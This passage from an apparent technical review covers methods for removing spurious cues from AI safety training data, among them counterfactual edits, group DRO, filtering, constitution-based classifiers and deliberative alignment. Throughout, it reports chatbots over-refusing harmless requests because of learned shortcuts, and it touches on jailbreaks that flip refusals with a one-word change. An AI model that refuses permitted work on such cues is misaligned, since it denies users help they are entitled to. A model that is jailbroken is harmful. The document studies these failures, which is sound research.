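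BERT depended less on such words to begin with. Trained on about 3,400 original reviews, it scored 90.2% on original reviews and 86.1% on revised ones. When half of a training set of the same size was revised reviews, it scored 88.5% and 95.1%, and its accuracy on Amazon product reviews rose from 80.0% to 85.1%. Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

BERT could tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, so the editing left a trace. This mattered little here because the workers edited in both directions, so a revised review was as likely to be positive as negative. Safety researchers often edit only from harmful to harmless, as Xue and colleagues did to make their triggers. Every edited text is then harmless, so any trace of editing predicts the label.

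Suppose a library's chatbot must refuse to help people avoid fines. An editor makes a forbidden request harmless by changing "How can I keep a book past its due date without paying?" to "How can I keep a book past its due date with the librarian's permission?" If many edits add a mention of permission, the model can learn to answer requests that mention it and refuse those that don't. It might refuse to explain how to keep a book dry on a boat. The developer could prevent this by also editing harmless requests into forbidden ones, and by mentioning permission in some requests that remain forbidden.

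Another weakness of very small edits is that they tend to be simple and repetitive. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make looser edits that changed more of each review. In some settings, training on these worked better than training on the edits people had made.

### Training for the worst group

Group-robust training keeps the data as it is and changes what the training minimises. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the examples into groups, one for each combination of label and cue. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Their method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

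min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

Here θ is the model's parameters, n_g is the number of examples in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one example. In the worked example, suppose the model can learn either the position rule or a rule about harm that is wrong 10% of the time in every group. The table uses the error rate as the loss.

| Group | Examples | Position rule | Harm rule |
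|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, request last | 950 | 0% | 10% |
| Harmful, request elsewhere | 50 | 100% | 10% |
| Harmless, request last | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| Harmless, request elsewhere | 900 | 0% | 10% |
| Average over all examples | 2,000 | 7.5% | 10% |
| Worst group | | 100% | 10% |

Ordinary training prefers the position rule, and group DRO prefers the harm rule.

A large network can minimise this objective by memorising the 150 exceptions. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, so prioritising the worst group has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues found this on photographs of faces, where hair colour was the label and gender was the cue. Group DRO and ordinary training both got about 41% accuracy on the worst group in the test data. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented memorisation, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%.

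On MultiNLI, where negation words were the cue, group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%. Giving the rare groups more weight didn't work on its own, and worst-group accuracy was 64.8%.

Group DRO requires the cue's value for every training example. Labeling it takes a lot of work for text collected from people but little for synthetic data, because the script can record where it put each request and which filler it used. The number of groups, however, grows quickly with the number of cues. The candle-wax dataset had seven cues unrelated to harm. With two values for each cue and two labels, there would be 256 groups. All but two would be empty in that dataset, and group DRO can't learn from an empty group.

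### Retraining only the last layer

A model that uses a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In one version of the training data, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. A network trained on this version got 38.4% right in its worst group when tested on images with both kinds of bird on both kinds of background. The same network got 94% on plain grey backgrounds, so it had also learned to recognise the birds.

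Their repair replaces only the network's last layer, which combines the learned features into a decision. They train the new layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. On the standard Waterbirds data, where background and bird match 95% of the time, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, the cue was whether a comment mentioned a group such as women or Muslims. Worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, but average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

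The method needs cue labels only for the small set, and retraining takes minutes. But it depends on the network having learned the intended feature, which may not happen when a much simpler cue predicts the label perfectly. For example, with the images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, the new last layer couldn't recover the photographs' content well.

This repair suits safety probes because a simple probe works like a last layer on top of a language model. A developer could retrain the probe on a few hundred balanced examples without changing the language model. The repair suits chatbots less well because a chatbot's last layer scores every possible next token, not just two options for refusing and answering.

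### Filtering out easy examples

If nobody knows what the cue is, the developer can remove the examples that a simple classifier finds easiest, on the theory that artifacts make them easy. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, study a method called AFLite:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, and use it to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
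2. Split those examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and test it on the other.
3. Score each example by how often the classifiers predicted its label correctly.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples and repeat, until few easy ones are left or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

They applied this to SNLI, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the remaining examples, and tested it on the HANS examples where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer. These examples come in three kinds, one for the overlap rule and one for each of its two narrower versions.

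| Training data | Examples | Any word overlap | Hypothesis is a run of words from the premise | Hypothesis is a complete phrase or clause from the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 550,000 | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random sample | 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered | 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Training on the filtered data gave better results than training on three times as much unfiltered data. Some of the gain may come from the model answering "entailment" less often in general, since that answer is wrong for every example in this test. On other tests of language inference, the filtered and full datasets gave similar results.

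Filtering doesn't remove every artifact. After stricter filtering to 92,000 examples, a classifier that saw only the hypotheses still scored 48.5%, down from 72.0%. People also did worse on the filtered examples, scoring 77.8%, down from 88.1%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may discard examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. With images, the loss of data outweighed the benefit. A network trained on the filtered 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored 10.4% on a set of difficult pictures, while one trained on the full collection scored 20.6%.

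In safety data, filtering out the easiest examples may remove the most plainly harmful requests, which a developer especially wants the model to refuse. Filtering also works only if some examples break the pattern. If the script always put harmful requests last and never put harmless ones there, all the examples would be equally easy to classify by position, and no subset would be free of the cue.

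### Data generated from written rules

The repairs so far start from existing data. For Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues instead build the data from a constitution, a written description of the rule the model should learn. For chemical weapons, the constitution forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. It also lists related subjects that are permitted, such as the properties of household chemicals and school chemistry, so words about chemistry appear with both labels. The researchers describe these permitted categories as essential for limiting over-refusal.

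They then vary the form of the generated text by translating and paraphrasing it, changing the system prompt, wrapping requests in known jailbreak techniques, and combining several of these changes. Another model generates new attacks, including long ones that it builds from templates.

Varying the form helps only if the changes reach both the harmful and the harmless examples. HaloGuard translated only harmful examples, which created a new cue. Constitutional Classifiers may also have an artifact, because its extra pool of harmless requests came from contractors and has no harmful counterpart. Some of the classifiers' sensitivity to form is intentional, because the input classifier learns to block attempts to set up a code that would hide the chatbot's meaning.

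An early prototype resisted attacks well but refused far too many requests. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. On real traffic, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a successor to this system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which replaces the separate input and output checks with a classifier that judges each response together with its prompt. A probe that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic when it ran alongside it without blocking anything. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

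This is strong evidence that classifiers trained on synthetic data can work on real requests. It doesn't isolate the effect of the data, since the underlying models and the classifier design changed too. A low overall rate can also hide a problem with one subject. If 20 in 10,000 requests were harmless questions about dangerous-sounding chemistry, a system that flagged a quarter of them and nothing else would have an overall rate of 0.05%.

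### Training on reasoning about a policy

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, also starts from written rules but teaches them to the chatbot itself. The developers give a model a request and the relevant part of the safety policy, and the model reasons about the policy before it answers. A judge model that also has the policy selects good examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so the model has to learn the policy's content. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using the judge to provide the reward.

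Training a model on reasoning about a policy should weaken shortcuts. A model can use a cue such as the request's position to decide when to start a stock refusal. But reasoning about a policy has to mention what the request is for and which rule applies, and the model can't predict those words from position. It could still decide from a cue and then write reasoning to match.

The evidence is encouraging but indirect. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, models trained with reasoning refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words, than models trained with plain SFT. This suggests that the models trained with reasoning relied less on vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether they relied less on position, filler or format. Their training also wasn't the full deliberative alignment procedure. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes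 unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model, which suggests that habits from earlier training can survive.

A developer could test this directly by planting the same position cue in two training sets, one with reasoning and one with plain refusals, and training a model on each. The developer would then move the requests to different positions and compare how much each model's refusals changed.

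### Removing knowledge instead of teaching refusal

Models that answer questions about images can learn the same kind of shortcut. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that safety fine-tuning had tied refusals to superficial patterns in the questions' text, including particular question words. Changing a single word could therefore make the model comply with a harmful request, and the model refused harmless questions whose wording matched those patterns.

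The researchers propose *machine unlearning*, which trains a model to lose harmful knowledge instead of training it to refuse. The training uses no safety labels, so the model can't learn to predict a label from a question word. They report better resistance to attacks, fewer unnecessary refusals and preserved performance on ordinary image questions.

Unlearning still needs examples of what to remove and what to keep. If those two sets differ in style, a model could learn to lose the knowledge only when a prompt matches the style of the first set. Removing knowledge also doesn't suit every kind of harm. For example, a chatbot needs to know how fraud works to help someone recognise it.

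### Does patching ever end?

In their work on system and user messages, Wang and colleagues argue that finding and fixing shortcuts one at a time leads to an endless cycle. Their own experiments are the best evidence for this, because after they dealt with a shortcut based on task type, they found another based on closeness to the start of the text.

The same experiments also support patching, even when the repairs are incomplete. Adding examples with the two messages swapped more than doubled the model's resistance to two sets of attacks. In Meta-SecAlign, varying the position of injections turned a nearly useless agent into a capable one.

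Wang and colleagues propose an alternative, position-enhanced fine-tuning, which strengthens a signal that always marks the boundary between roles. No such signal separates harmful requests from harmless ones in real use, so a developer can't make the correct feature easier to learn in the same way.

Synthetic data shortens the cycle. The position, filler, headings and templates are all set in a script, so a developer can list them and randomise them together before training. The style of the model that wrote the text and the habits of human editors are harder to list. For those, the developer can use cue-only classifiers and searches like SURF, and can stop when performance drops only slightly on test data from another source. Feng and colleagues' method of switching off components can repair a guard without new training data, but it too needs examples of a known mistake.

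### The cost in weaker refusal

Repairs that reduce over-refusal often make a model refuse harmful requests less reliably. The table shows results for trigger-matched data from Xue and colleagues and for two other methods, SCANS and contrastive refinement, tested by Lu and colleagues. SCANS changes a model's activations as it runs. Contrastive refinement separates harmful prompts from harmless prompts that resemble them before safety training. Each arrow goes from the result with ordinary safety training to the result with the repair.

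| Repair and model | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Failures on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger-matched data, SFT, Llama 3 | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
| Trigger-matched data, SFT with compliant openings, Llama 2 | 99.9% → 55.3% | 18.2% → 25.1% |
| Trigger-matched data, reinforcement learning, Llama 3 | 98.5% → 57.1% | 8.2% → 25.3% |
| SCANS, Llama 3 | 41% → 14% | 7% → 12% |
| Contrastive refinement, Llama 3 | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |

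The loss of safety varies widely. With reinforcement learning, trigger-matched data tripled the attack success rate. Contrastive refinement reduced over-refusal about as much as SCANS did, with a loss of two points instead of five. A failure in the first three rows is a response without a refusal phrase, and some of these may be harmless. In the last two rows, it is a response that a guard model judged unsafe.

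When a repair lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests, part of the drop may be the loss of protection that the shortcut had provided. In the invented example from the previous section, the chatbot refused 98% of harmful requests in news reports and 61% of those in other documents. A repair that removed only the effect of the news reports would lower the first figure towards the second and leave the second unchanged. A benchmark that always puts harmful requests in news reports would show a loss of up to 37 points, although the chatbot could recognise harm as well as before.

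Another part may come from a general shift towards answering. Raising a guard's threshold similarly reduces false alarms and increases missed harm without changing what the guard has learned. A fair comparison must therefore hold one kind of error constant. For this reason, Lu and colleagues adjusted the strength of SCANS to bring its safety close to that of the other methods.

Reducing over-refusal doesn't have to make a model less safe. Contrastive refinement made the smallest Qwen model both safer and less prone to over-refusal, and the newer Constitutional Classifiers flagged less traffic while resisting attacks better. When Kim and Kim removed stock refusal statements from the training data, over-refusal fell sharply, and safety showed no consistent decline on one of their two measures.
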